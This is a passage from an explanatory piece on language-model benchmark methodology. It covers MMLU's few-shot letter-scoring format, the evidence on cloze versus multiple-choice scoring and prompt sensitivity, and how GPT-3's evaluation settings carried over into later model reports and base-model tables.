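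MMLU also left out training sets because many specialised subjects don't have thousands of free questions. In law, there were fewer than 5,000 questions from the US multistate bar exam, even though one legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes. Without training sets, the team could include subjects with only a few hundred available questions.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also describes an attempt to train a specialist model for Professional Law. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored 32.8% after fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions. It scored 36.1% when it was first trained on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases. This supports the paper's view that practice questions alone don't teach the law, although the summaries added only 3.3 percentage points. RoBERTa had only 125 million parameters, so a larger model might have gained more from both the questions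 and the summaries.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions for MMLU because these are simple to score. Some researchers thought benchmarks should move towards having models write text, but Hendrycks and colleagues replied that generated text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

The MMLU paper also said that testing with few or no examples was closer to how people are examined. That is true of the lack of training questions, but less so of how the answers are given. A person taking a mathematics exam can usually work on paper before choosing an option, whereas GPT-3 had to choose immediately.

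### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, where they were called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Davinci is the full model with 175 billion parameters. All the GPT-3 scores in this table are for few-shot prompts:

| Model | Humanities | Social sciences | Science and mathematics | Other | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
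| GPT-3 Ada | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 32.8 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 45.6 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 48.9 |

The full GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. A test-taker who knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest at random would get about the same score. GPT-3's best subject was US Foreign Policy, at 69%, and its worst was College Chemistry, at 26%.

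With no examples in the prompt, the full model scored about 37.7%, and its accuracy rose with each example added. The total gain of about 6 points is far smaller than on WebQuestions, perhaps because GPT-3 doesn't need examples of how to phrase an answer when the software compares only four letters.

UnifiedQA did better than GPT-3 with far fewer parameters. It is a version of T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on existing question-answering datasets, and it had no further training for MMLU. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9%, and one with 3 billion scored 43.7%, almost the same as the full GPT-3. The comparison isn't exact, because UnifiedQA generated text and the software chose the option that overlapped most with that text. Leaving out a marker at the end of the input also lowered UnifiedQA's score by several points, while GPT-3's accuracy was often similar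 across formats.

The scores of the three smaller GPT-3 models are harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that models with up to 13 billion parameters performed at chance and that meaningful progress had only just become possible. However, OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models it sold, and these three, called Ada, Babbage and Curie, were probably smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues assumed. EleutherAI ran them on four other benchmarks and compared the results with those in the GPT-3 paper. Their scores matched those of models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, not the 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion that Hendrycks and colleagues had listed. EleutherAI called this evidence suggestive, not conclusive. If EleutherAI's estimates are right, the MMLU results include no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they cannot show how suddenly scores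 improved as the models grew.

A score near 25% doesn't show that a model has learned nothing about the subjects. GPT-2 was much smaller than Curie, but it scored 6 points higher after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Hendrycks and colleagues later listed a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters on their leaderboard at 43.2%, just below the few-shot score of the full model. The full model reached 53.9% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have taught these models some facts as well as the format, but Biderman and colleagues found a large gap between formats without any fine-tuning. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% with MMLU-style letters. The letter format may also have lowered the smaller GPT-3 models' scores.

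Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the questions. GPT-3 should assign an unusually high probability to a memorised question, so they compared the average probability of the questions in each subject with GPT-3's accuracy. Accuracy tended to be lower in subjects with more probable questions, the opposite of what widespread memorisation would produce. But subject averages could hide a few memorised questions.

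### Elementary mathematics and college medicine

GPT-3 scored 47.4% on College Medicine, 35.0% on College Mathematics and 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics. Nine of its ten worst subjects were in science or mathematics and involved calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that GPT-3 picks up declarative knowledge (knowing that something is true) more readily than procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). They offered this as only part of the explanation, since GPT-3 was also weak on law and moral scenarios.

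*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* illustrated the idea with the order of operations in arithmetic, which American schools teach with the acronym PEMDAS. GPT-3 could say what the letters stand for: parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition, subtraction. But it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3, the result of ignoring the parentheses, instead of 4.

Another possible explanation is that a model knows every step of a method but has too few layers to carry them all out in a single pass. GPT-3 processes a prompt in 96 layers, one after another, before it produces the probabilities of the next token. If a question takes several steps, GPT-3 has to work out each intermediate result in one layer and use it in a later one. If MMLU let the model write out its working, every new token would start another pass through all the layers, and the model could read earlier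 results from the text.

Consider an invented question:

```
What is (5 + 3) × 4 − 6?
A. 11
B. 26
C. −16
D. 32
Answer:
```

The calculation goes from 8 to 32 to 26, and the model then has to find the letter next to 26. Ignoring the parentheses gives 11, subtracting before multiplying gives −16, and stopping a step early gives 32. A model that picks A might not know that parentheses come first, might know the rule but fail to carry the 8 into the multiplication, or might be guessing, and the tester sees the same letter in every case.

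The two explanations are hard to separate because questions that require a procedure also tend to require intermediate results, while many medical questions can be answered by recalling a fact in one step. GPT-3's different scores in medicine and elementary mathematics could therefore reflect a lack of procedural skill, a lack of room to write out intermediate results, or both.

The PEMDAS example has the same limitation, since GPT-3 had to answer straight after the equals sign. It is still some evidence for the original suggestion, because a two-step calculation with such small numbers should not need much space for intermediate steps. OpenAI's arithmetic tests don't show which explanation is right, because GPT-3 would have trouble with calculations that combine several steps under either one.

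A better test would ask the same questions twice, having the model answer with a letter immediately the first time and write out its working first the second time. If the score rose sharply with working, the model probably had the skill but needed to write out the steps, whereas a score that stayed low would make a lack of skill more likely. Any solved examples would have to be chosen carefully, because examples with full working could teach the model the method. Researchers later made comparisons of this kind, but the 2020 results include only immediate answers.

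Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that GPT-3 learns subjects in an unusual order, partly because it did better in college mathematics than in elementary mathematics. That gap is only about 5 points and could be due to chance, since a score of 35% on 100 questions, the minimum for an MMLU subject, has a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction. Chance is unlikely to explain the 17.5-point gap between medicine and elementary mathematics.

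### Still run as its paper described

Biderman and colleagues placed well-known benchmarks on a timeline with the releases of BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Only two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems), are still usually run on language models the way their original papers describe.

Many older benchmarks were designed for fine-tuned systems, so researchers had to make up their own prompts and scoring rules for language models, and they often made different choices. MMLU came after GPT-3, and its creators published their evaluation code along with the questions. According to Hugging Face, the team behind Meta's LLaMA models adapted that code for its own tests. In their evaluation harness, Biderman and colleagues use a benchmark's official implementation whenever it is clear and language model developers haven't agreed on another method.

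Recent reports still follow the 2020 procedure closely. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which introduces a small open model, used five-shot prompts and took the most probable letter from A to D as the answer. Its base model, with 3.3 billion parameters, scored 49.3%, higher than the full GPT-3, which has over 50 times as many parameters. *MobileMoE* (2026), which covers models for phones and similar devices, used five shots for both base and instruction-tuned models. *Think Twice* (2026) gives a five-shot score for base models but adds a separate cloze score, which can be far lower. One model scored 76.7% with five shots and 48.0% in the cloze format.

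Implementations of the procedure differ and have produced conflicting scores. Before version 0.4.0, the harness that Biderman and colleagues maintain compared the answer texts instead of the letters. In HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, the model has to write out the letter, because services such as the one for Anthropic's Claude 3 don't provide token probabilities (Stanford CRFM, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024). *Position* (2026), a study of how researchers support claims that a model is the best, used ten benchmarks that were still actively maintained in 2025, including this version of MMLU. The other nine date from 2024 or 2025.

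## Why did the format suit base models, and does it still?

A base model can only continue a text, so a test question works only if the right answer is also the most likely continuation. A question alone doesn't guarantee that, because on a web page the next line may be another question, a list of links or a reply from someone who doesn't know the answer. Solved examples narrow the possibilities. After three questions with one-word answers, the most likely text after a fourth question is another one-word answer. The examples show what the task is and what an answer looks like, as an instruction does for a chat model.

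### One missing word

The clearest example is LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Suppose a passage ends with "She put the key in the front", and the missing word is "door". A base model may give a lot of probability to "pocket", since the sentence could continue "pocket of her bag". Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must end the sentence. Earlier testers had partly worked around this problem by banning words that are normally followed by more text.

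For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises. With invented sentences, the prompt looks like this:

```
Maria made tea and handed Tom his ____. → cup
The dog chased the stick and brought it ____. → back
She had the right key, but it would not open the ____. →
```

GPT-3 got 76.2% of the words right with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The best earlier system had scored 68.0%. GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none, and Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples to recognise the pattern. But the zero-shot prompt didn't use the blank and the arrow, so part of the difference between 76.2% and the other two scores could come from the layout. The gain of almost 14 points from one example to several is a cleaner measure of the effect of adding examples, since the layout stayed the same.

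The smallest version of GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, scored almost 20 points lower on the few-shot exercises than on the plain passage. A model has to be good enough at recognizing patterns before examples can help it. But with several examples, the version with 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG, an earlier model with 17 billion.

Examples made little difference on HellaSwag, where GPT-3 scored 78.9% with none, 78.1% with one and 79.3% with several. The software supplied the possible endings and compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to them, so GPT-3 didn't have to generate an answer of the right length. The task was also already to continue a passage.

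### Teaching a task or pointing to one

Researchers disagree about whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one that appeared many times in its pretraining data. Brown and colleagues called the process "in-context learning" but chose their terms to leave both possibilities open.

Reynolds and McDonell argued in 2021 that examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned. If they are right, a well-worded description could sometimes work as well as examples, and a model might score low only because the prompt pointed it to the wrong task.

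In 2022, Min and colleagues tested whether models learn a task from the way a prompt's examples pair text with labels. They gave the examples random labels, so in a prompt about film reviews, "a wonderful evening" might be labelled "negative". Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly, although a model that learned the task from the pairs should have done badly. The models relied more on other things the examples showed, such as the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout.

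That result is good evidence for recognition on familiar tasks like judging reviews. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because some tasks depend on a rule the model couldn't have known in advance. If a prompt pairs fruits with 7 and tools with 3, the model can learn which number goes with which group only from the examples. Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on artificial tasks that were unlikely to appear in its training text. In one, the model had to remove random symbols from a word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, more steeply in larger models. A written description of the task also helped.

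The dispute affects what a few-shot score means. If five examples only identify the task, the score mostly reflects what the model learned in pretraining, which is what MMLU was designed to measure. If the model learns from the examples, the score also reflects how quickly it learns. The first reading is more plausible for questions about medicine or history, since five examples can hardly teach the subject.

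### One computation per question

The format was also faster to run. A letter score takes one run of the model per question, and a cloze score takes one run per option. If a model writes 200 tokens of reasoning for each of MMLU's 14,079 test questions, it produces about 2.8 million tokens. Each token takes little computation because the software can store its work on the earlier text, but the model has to generate the tokens for each question one at a time.

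Scores are also easy to repeat. Comparing probabilities involves no random sampling, so the same model and prompt give the same result apart from tiny numerical differences. Written reasoning usually involves sampling, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, averages results over 32 attempts at the 2026 problems of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and over 16 attempts at GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

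Comparing the probabilities of the answer choices also avoids having to find the answer in generated text. This matters more for a base model than for a chat model, because a base model often keeps writing after its answer and may invent the next question in the list.

Most base models of the time had little to gain from written reasoning. When Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often scored lower than when they answered directly. A research group that could only run a model with 7 billion parameters therefore had no strong reason to generate the extra tokens.

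### Tests during training

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether training is going well. They also train small models on different candidate datasets and use the scores to choose the data for a large model. These models may be unable to follow an instruction or solve a problem in writing, but they can already assign a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one.

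Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, examined which versions of the format work best for this purpose. They used 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. The models shared one design and differed in their training data, which was in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Qian and colleagues tested 11 checkpoints of each model on 80 tasks and judged every test set-up by three measures:

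- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score. It is high if scores keep rising as training goes on.
- Non-randomness is the gap between the best final score and the score of a random guesser, divided by the usual fluctuation between late checkpoints.
- Ranking consistency shows how well the ranking of the models at one checkpoint agrees with the ranking at the next.

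They then compared pairs of set-ups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option won. Five-shot prompts beat zero-shot prompts in 70% of these comparisons, and in 84% on monotonicity alone. The next table adds results for three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Option | Wins, 2-billion models | Wins, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice format | 20% | 38% |
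| Scoring by accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Scoring by the probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |

MMLU has models answer with letters and scores them by accuracy, which are two of the least informative options for small models. Accuracy doesn't capture gradual progress. Suppose the probability of the right answer climbs from 0.10 to 0.30 during training while a wrong answer stays at 0.35. Accuracy on that question is zero at every checkpoint, whereas the probability of the right answer shows the improvement as it happens.

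The choice of evaluation set-up can affect which data a developer buys or collects. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two five-shot set-ups, and the order was largely reversed from one to the other. The model trained on the web dataset MADLAD-400 came first in one and last in the other. The set-ups differed in format, scoring rule and averaging method, so the reversal can't be attributed to the format alone.

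The evidence about scale is thin because it comes from only three models, and the comparison of formats covers only Finnish and Norwegian tasks. The three measures also favor tests that give a steady signal, but a steady signal isn't necessarily valid. A test of a single narrow skill could do well on all three.

### Picking a letter is a skill

Robinson and Wingate found that models varied greatly in their ability to match an option with its letter, which they studied separately from knowledge of the subject. A model without this ability may be able to give the correct answer, "Bolivia", in words but be unable to pick its letter, B.

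Biderman and colleagues compared the two formats on ARC-Challenge, the set of harder school science questions, with no examples in the prompt. A guesser would get about 25%:

| Model | Cloze format | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The margins of error are all below 3 points, so only Llama-2-7B's two scores are too close to tell apart. Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points in the cloze format and by more than 46 in the multiple-choice format. The questions and models are the same, so most of the extra gap must come from how well each model handles a list of options. Listing the alternatives together helps Mistral-7B, but Falcon-7B cannot use them.

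Examples in the prompt don't necessarily solve the problem. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Falcon-7B scored barely above chance when answering with letters, even when given five examples.

Some recent small models have the same weakness. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on an openly documented model, tests OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model with about a billion parameters. After training on 4 trillion tokens, OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9% on MMLU with letter answers. *Project Greenhouse* lists Open-1B at 25.9%. Neither score is much evidence of what these models have learned. For most multiple-choice benchmarks in its main comparison, *OPEN-1B* follows the OLMES standard and reports the better of a cloze score and a letter score. Its separate MMLU column uses only letters, to save compute.

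The cloze format hides differences between stronger models. For the base models in *Think Twice*, five-shot MMLU scores with letters range from 43.3% to 77.5%, while cloze scores range only from 38.8% to 49.7%. One model leads another by almost 5 points with letters but trails it by about 1 point in the cloze format. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) also tests its models in both formats on every benchmark.

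Models can pick up the letter skill in pretraining if their training text contains enough multiple-choice questions, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same extra training on questions similar to the test before testing them. Once they also accounted for the amount of pretraining, much of the newer models' advantage disappeared. Differences in practice could also explain at least part of the gap between Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, but the table above doesn't show how much practice each model had.

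Extra training of this kind puts the models on an equal footing, but the new scores describe the models after brief training on exam questions. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves as released would still need its original score.

### Luck in the choice of examples

A more basic worry about few-shot scores is how much they depend on the prompt. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy on some tasks could range from near chance to near the best published results, depending on the prompt's wording, the examples and their order. Lu and colleagues found the same year that the same examples could produce good or poor results depending on their order alone, and that an order that suited one model often didn't suit another. Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders, and a benchmark with a fixed prompt uses one of them.

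One cause is that a model may be biased towards a particular label whatever the question, for example because the last two examples happened to have that label. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a meaningless input such as "N/A", measured its bias towards each label, and adjusted the probabilities to cancel that bias. This made the scores higher and less variable, but it added a step that testers could carry out in different ways.

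A simpler answer is to average over many prompts. OpenAI drew new examples for every test question, so a GPT-3 score on 2,000 questions averages over 2,000 draws, and one unlucky set has almost no effect on it. MMLU's fixed examples may suit some models better than others, but each of its 57 subjects has its own set, which reduces the risk somewhat. Qian and colleagues found that tests with several wordings of the prompt gave a better signal than tests with one. The single wording did better in only 37% of its comparisons for the small models and 35% for the larger ones.

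Perez and colleagues argued in 2021 that many few-shot results were not truly few-shot, because researchers often chose the prompt or the number of examples by trying several versions on a large set of labelled questions. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the few examples, the prompts did barely better than randomly chosen ones and much worse than those chosen with the larger set.

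The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use a model on a new task with only a handful of labelled examples. It is weaker when a benchmark fixes the prompt in advance, because nobody then tunes anything for a particular model. But a milder form of it applies to reporting the better of two formats. The choice is obvious if a model scores 38% in one format and 27% in the other, but if the scores are 43.5% and 42.8%, the difference is mostly due to chance.

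### Base-model tables in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models still publish a table of scores for the base model, separate from the scores of the finished chat model. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company DeepSeek, also Chinese, gives similar tables in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *K2-Horizon*, which has no connection with Kimi K2, tests its models before the final training for chat. The numbers in this table are shots, and a dash means that the report doesn't list the benchmark for its base models:

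| Benchmark | *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | *DeepSeek-V4* | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | *K2-Horizon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5, probabilities | 5, exact match | – | 0, accuracy |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, up to ten options) | 5, generated | 5, exact match | 5, exact match | 0, accuracy |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 5, generated | 5, exact match | 5, exact match | – |
| HellaSwag | 5, probabilities | 0, exact match | 0, exact match | – |
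| ARC-Challenge | 0, probabilities | – | – | – |
| TriviaQA | 5, generated | 5, exact match | – | – |
| DROP | – | 1, F1 | 1, F1 | – |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 3, generated | 3, exact match | 3, exact match | 0, accuracy |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 8, generated | 8, exact match | 8, exact match | 0, accuracy |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4, generated | 4, exact match | 4, exact match | – |

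The first three reports use few-shot prompts for most of these benchmarks, and five shots remain the usual number for questions about knowledge. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* is the most explicit about scoring. The software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options for MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, while the model writes its answer for the other benchmarks in the table. The report doesn't specify whether the options compared are letters or full texts, a choice that matters a lot for weaker models.

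The label "exact match" in the DeepSeek tables means that the final answer has to match the stored one, but a model could give that answer immediately or after written working. DeepSeek's descriptions of its base-model tests don't specify which. Written working is much more likely for GSM8K, because the problems take several steps, the customary eight-shot prompt contains worked solutions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model scores 92.6%. Most of these tables therefore still use few-shot prompting, but direct answering probably survives only for some benchmarks.

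MMLU no longer separates DeepSeek's base models well. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the three models score from 87.8% to 90.1% on MMLU, but from 65.5% to 73.5% on MMLU-Pro. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* left MMLU, TriviaQA and several other benchmarks out of its table. It gives no reason, but the narrow range of MMLU scores would justify dropping MMLU.

The two DeepSeek reports also show how little some prompt and scoring choices now matter for strong models. Both reports give scores for the base models of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams, each model scored 1.3 points higher in the second report, which used three to five examples, than in the first, which used none. On MultiLoKo, a multilingual test of local knowledge, DeepSeek replaced exact match with a language model judge, and the scores moved by less than half a point. Other,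 unreported changes could have affected these scores, but the shifts are much smaller than the 27-point gain that examples gave GPT-3 on WebQuestions.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* adds a test that contains no questions at all. The software gives the model documents that DeepSeek had kept for testing, such as internal notes, private code and academic material, and measures how well it predicts them. For a text of B bytes, cut into tokens t₁ to tₙ, the score is

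$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

A lower number is better because it means the model gave the real text higher probabilities. The measure tests a base model on exactly what it learned to do, so it needs no examples, answer letters or answer format. Dividing by bytes makes results comparable between models that split text into different tokens. However, the test requires access to the model's probabilities, so DeepSeek ran it mainly on its own models. A difference in bits per byte also doesn't show how many more questions a model can answer.

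### Base models that already answer questions

The original case for examples was that a base model had been trained mostly on ordinary text and couldn't infer what a tester wanted. That is less true of recent models. *K2-Horizon* describes a pretraining corpus, nearly 17% of which consists of worked solutions to problems, with the reasoning written out. Each mathematics document is a problem followed by a reasoning trace and then the answer. Once a model has been trained on hundreds of millions of such documents, the most natural continuation of a problem is a long piece of reasoning. A prompt that asks for a bare number then works against the model's training.

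The same developers used a program to add one to five questions, with correct answers, to each of their best web pages. The questions were about the page's text, such as how often a certain letter occurs in it. The developers wanted to teach the model to extract information from a document, but the added text also trained it on many lines that begin "Question:" and "Answer:".

*K2-Horizon* goes on to test its models after mid-training, a late stage of training on selected data, which in this case included conversations and instructions. It notes that this gives them an advantage over ordinary base models and a disadvantage against finished chat models. For comparison, it also tests three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in base and finished versions. The next table shows the largest and the smallest of the three. MMLU, BBH and GSM8K had no examples in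 the prompt:

| Benchmark | 9B base | 9B finished | 0.8B base | 0.8B finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.4 | 88.1 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| BBH | 81.0 | 91.6 | 23.0 | 37.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 | 95.5 | 50.7 | 48.6 |
| AIME 2026 | 85.1 | 87.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 80.4 | 89.9 | 38.9 | 61.0 |

The larger base model comes within 3 points of the finished one on MMLU, GSM8K and AIME 2026. It solved 85% of the AIME problems, which a model of this size could not be expected to do by answering immediately, so it almost certainly wrote out its reasoning. It also followed most of the instructions in IFEval, although *K2-Horizon* marks it as a model that has not seen chat data. Its pretraining text probably contained many documents that look like instructions and responses. Size still matters, since the small base model is much further behind on BBH and IFEval.

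The base models in *Think Twice* did far worse on the same competition, solving at most one of the 30 AIME problems from 2026. The two reports test different models and may also use different prompts and output limits, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, the gap shows that readers can no longer tell from the label "base model" whether a model needs examples to understand a question.

Dropping the examples can bring back some of the problems they solved. During mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, its MMLU-Pro score fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and its GSM8K score by about 15. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint, and the training loss, which measures how well the model predicts its training text, didn't jump when the scores fell. A temporary change in how the model presents its answers could have caused the drop, but the developers didn't test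 that explanation. They also used different test procedures before and during mid-training, and warn readers not to treat the increase between the two sets of scores as progress.

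## How did the format spread to model reports and leaderboards?

Between 2021 and 2023, developers of large language models took most of their tests from reports on earlier models. They typically ran a new model on GPT-3's benchmarks, MMLU or both, and compared its scores with those in the earlier reports. Such a comparison is fair only if all the models were tested in the same way, so developers had a reason to keep the existing settings. They kept the number of shots much more consistently than the wording of the prompts or the scoring rule.

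### From Gopher to LLaMA

Five models show how this worked. All the MMLU scores in this table are for five-shot prompts:

| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | What the tests followed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind, 2021 | 280 billion | GPT-3's shot counts on factual questions, MMLU's five shots, its own prompts | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | 70 billion | Gopher's tasks and settings | 67.6 |
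| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 540 billion | GPT-3's shot counts on Natural Questions | 69.3 |
| OPT | Meta, 2022 | 175 billion | GPT-3's prompts and settings | Not tested |
| LLaMA | Meta, 2023 | 65 billion | GPT-3's settings, EleutherAI's scoring, MMLU's own examples | 63.4 |

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested DeepMind's Gopher model on 152 tasks in *Scaling Language Models*. They chose tasks in which a model estimates the probability of a given text, because they found this a general way to probe knowledge and reasoning. MMLU's 57 subjects each count as a task, and another 62 tasks come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. Gopher saw five examples and answered without written reasoning on both sets, which together made up more than three quarters of the tasks.

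Gopher's MMLU prompt was not the original one, though. With the geography questions from the earlier example, it looks like this:

```
A highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI answers multiple-choice questions about High School Geography.

Which of these countries has no coastline?
(A) Peru
(B) Bolivia
(C) Chile
(D) Ecuador
Answer: (B) Bolivia

[four more solved questions]

Which line of latitude runs through Kenya?
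(A) The Arctic Circle
(B) The Tropic of Cancer
(C) The Equator
(D) The Antarctic Circle
Answer:
```

The original MMLU prompt has a different opening line from Gopher's, no brackets around the letters, and only a letter as the answer to each solved question. Rae and colleagues still compared Gopher's 60.0% with the 43.9% that the MMLU paper reports for GPT-3. Nobody knows how much of the 16-point gap comes from the prompt.

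The problem is clearer on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils. OpenAI had used the cloze format for GPT-3, while DeepMind listed the options with letters for Gopher. On the high-school questions, Gopher scored 71.6%, compared with 46.8% for GPT-3 and 47.9% for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters. DeepMind also tried the cloze format, which raised the accuracy of its smaller models but lowered Gopher's. It used the format that suited its largest model and presented the result as a big advance over the earlier ones.

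DeepMind's next report, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), was more careful. It introduced Chinchilla to test whether a smaller model trained on more text could beat Gopher with the same amount of computing. DeepMind evaluated Chinchilla on largely the same tasks as Gopher "to allow for direct comparison", with the same evaluation details. Because DeepMind could run both models itself, the rise from Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU to Chinchilla's 67.6% is one of the cleanest comparisons between any two of these models. For RACE, the report warns that the scores of GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG are not comparable with DeepMind's because the prompts differ.

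*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* also corrected a mismatch on TriviaQA. In the Gopher report, GPT-3 leads Gopher by 71.2% to 57.2% with 64 examples, but the two models had answered different sets of questions. Gopher's came from a filtered set that researchers had used for systems that look up documents. The later paper lists scores on both sets. Gopher gets 61.3% on GPT-3's questions, so about 4 points of the 14-point gap came from the choice of questions.

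Meta built OPT as an openly documented counterpart to GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that they follow GPT-3 "by using their prompts and overall experimental setup". Their 16 main language tasks all come from the GPT-3 paper, which predates MMLU. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the tasks without examples in the prompt, but did worse on MultiRC, the SuperGLUE task with several correct answers per question. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3 itself on MultiRC through OpenAI's paid service, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score. They concluded that their method probably differed from OpenAI's and left MultiRC out of their averages. They could not check where the difference lay because OpenAI had described most of its set-up but had not released the code.

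Meta combined several precedents to evaluate LLaMA. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) cite the GPT-3 paper for their choice of zero-shot and few-shot tasks. They scored most cloze questions by log-likelihood per character, as EleutherAI's evaluation harness does, but followed GPT-3 in dividing by the unconditional probability for OpenBookQA and BoolQ. They tested common-sense questions without examples "as done in the language modeling community" and gave no other reason, apparently because the convention was enough by then. For MMLU, they used the benchmark's own five examples.

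The LLaMA paper went back to GPT-3's set-up for RACE. LLaMA-65B scored 51.6% on the high-school questions with no examples, while Chinchilla had scored 82.3% with lettered options and several examples. The two models are only about 4 points apart on MMLU, so most of the 31-point gap on RACE probably comes from how the two companies ran the test.

### Models that outsiders could not run

Meta could not test PaLM or Chinchilla because neither model was publicly available. As Biderman and colleagues point out, the LLaMA team had to take both models' scores from their reports. A fair comparison therefore required running LLaMA under the settings used in those reports.

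The effect is visible in the shot counts. On Natural Questions, OpenAI had tested GPT-3 with 0, 1 and 64 examples, and Google used the same three numbers for PaLM. DeepMind added a five-shot score for Gopher. Touvron and colleagues tested LLaMA with 0, 1, 5 and 64 examples, so every published score had a counterpart:

| Model | 0 shots | 1 shot | 5 shots | 64 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 14.6 | 23.0 | – | 29.9 |
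| Gopher | 10.1 | 20.1 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| Chinchilla | 16.6 | – | 31.5 | 35.5 |
| PaLM | 21.2 | 29.3 | – | 39.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 23.8 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 39.9 |

OpenAI chose 64 examples for GPT-3, though there is little scientific reason to use exactly that number. A developer who used 20, or let the model reason before answering, would have had no earlier scores to compare with. As more reports used the same setting, changing it meant losing more comparisons.

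People outside the companies also came to rely on the MMLU score. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score on future dates. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. DeepMind compared its models Gopher and Chinchilla with these forecasts. Gopher passed the 2022 figure about six months early, and Chinchilla passed the 2023 figure more than a year early. Forecasts like these are useful only if the test stays the same, which was another reason not to change it.

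The lack of access also affected independent testers. In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out to test leading models under the same conditions, but they could not run Google's PaLM 2 and had to print Google's own figures in brackets. They were also still waiting for access to Anthropic's Claude 2, so they compared it with OpenAI's latest models by running those models under the settings Anthropic had reported.

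### Shared code with preset prompts

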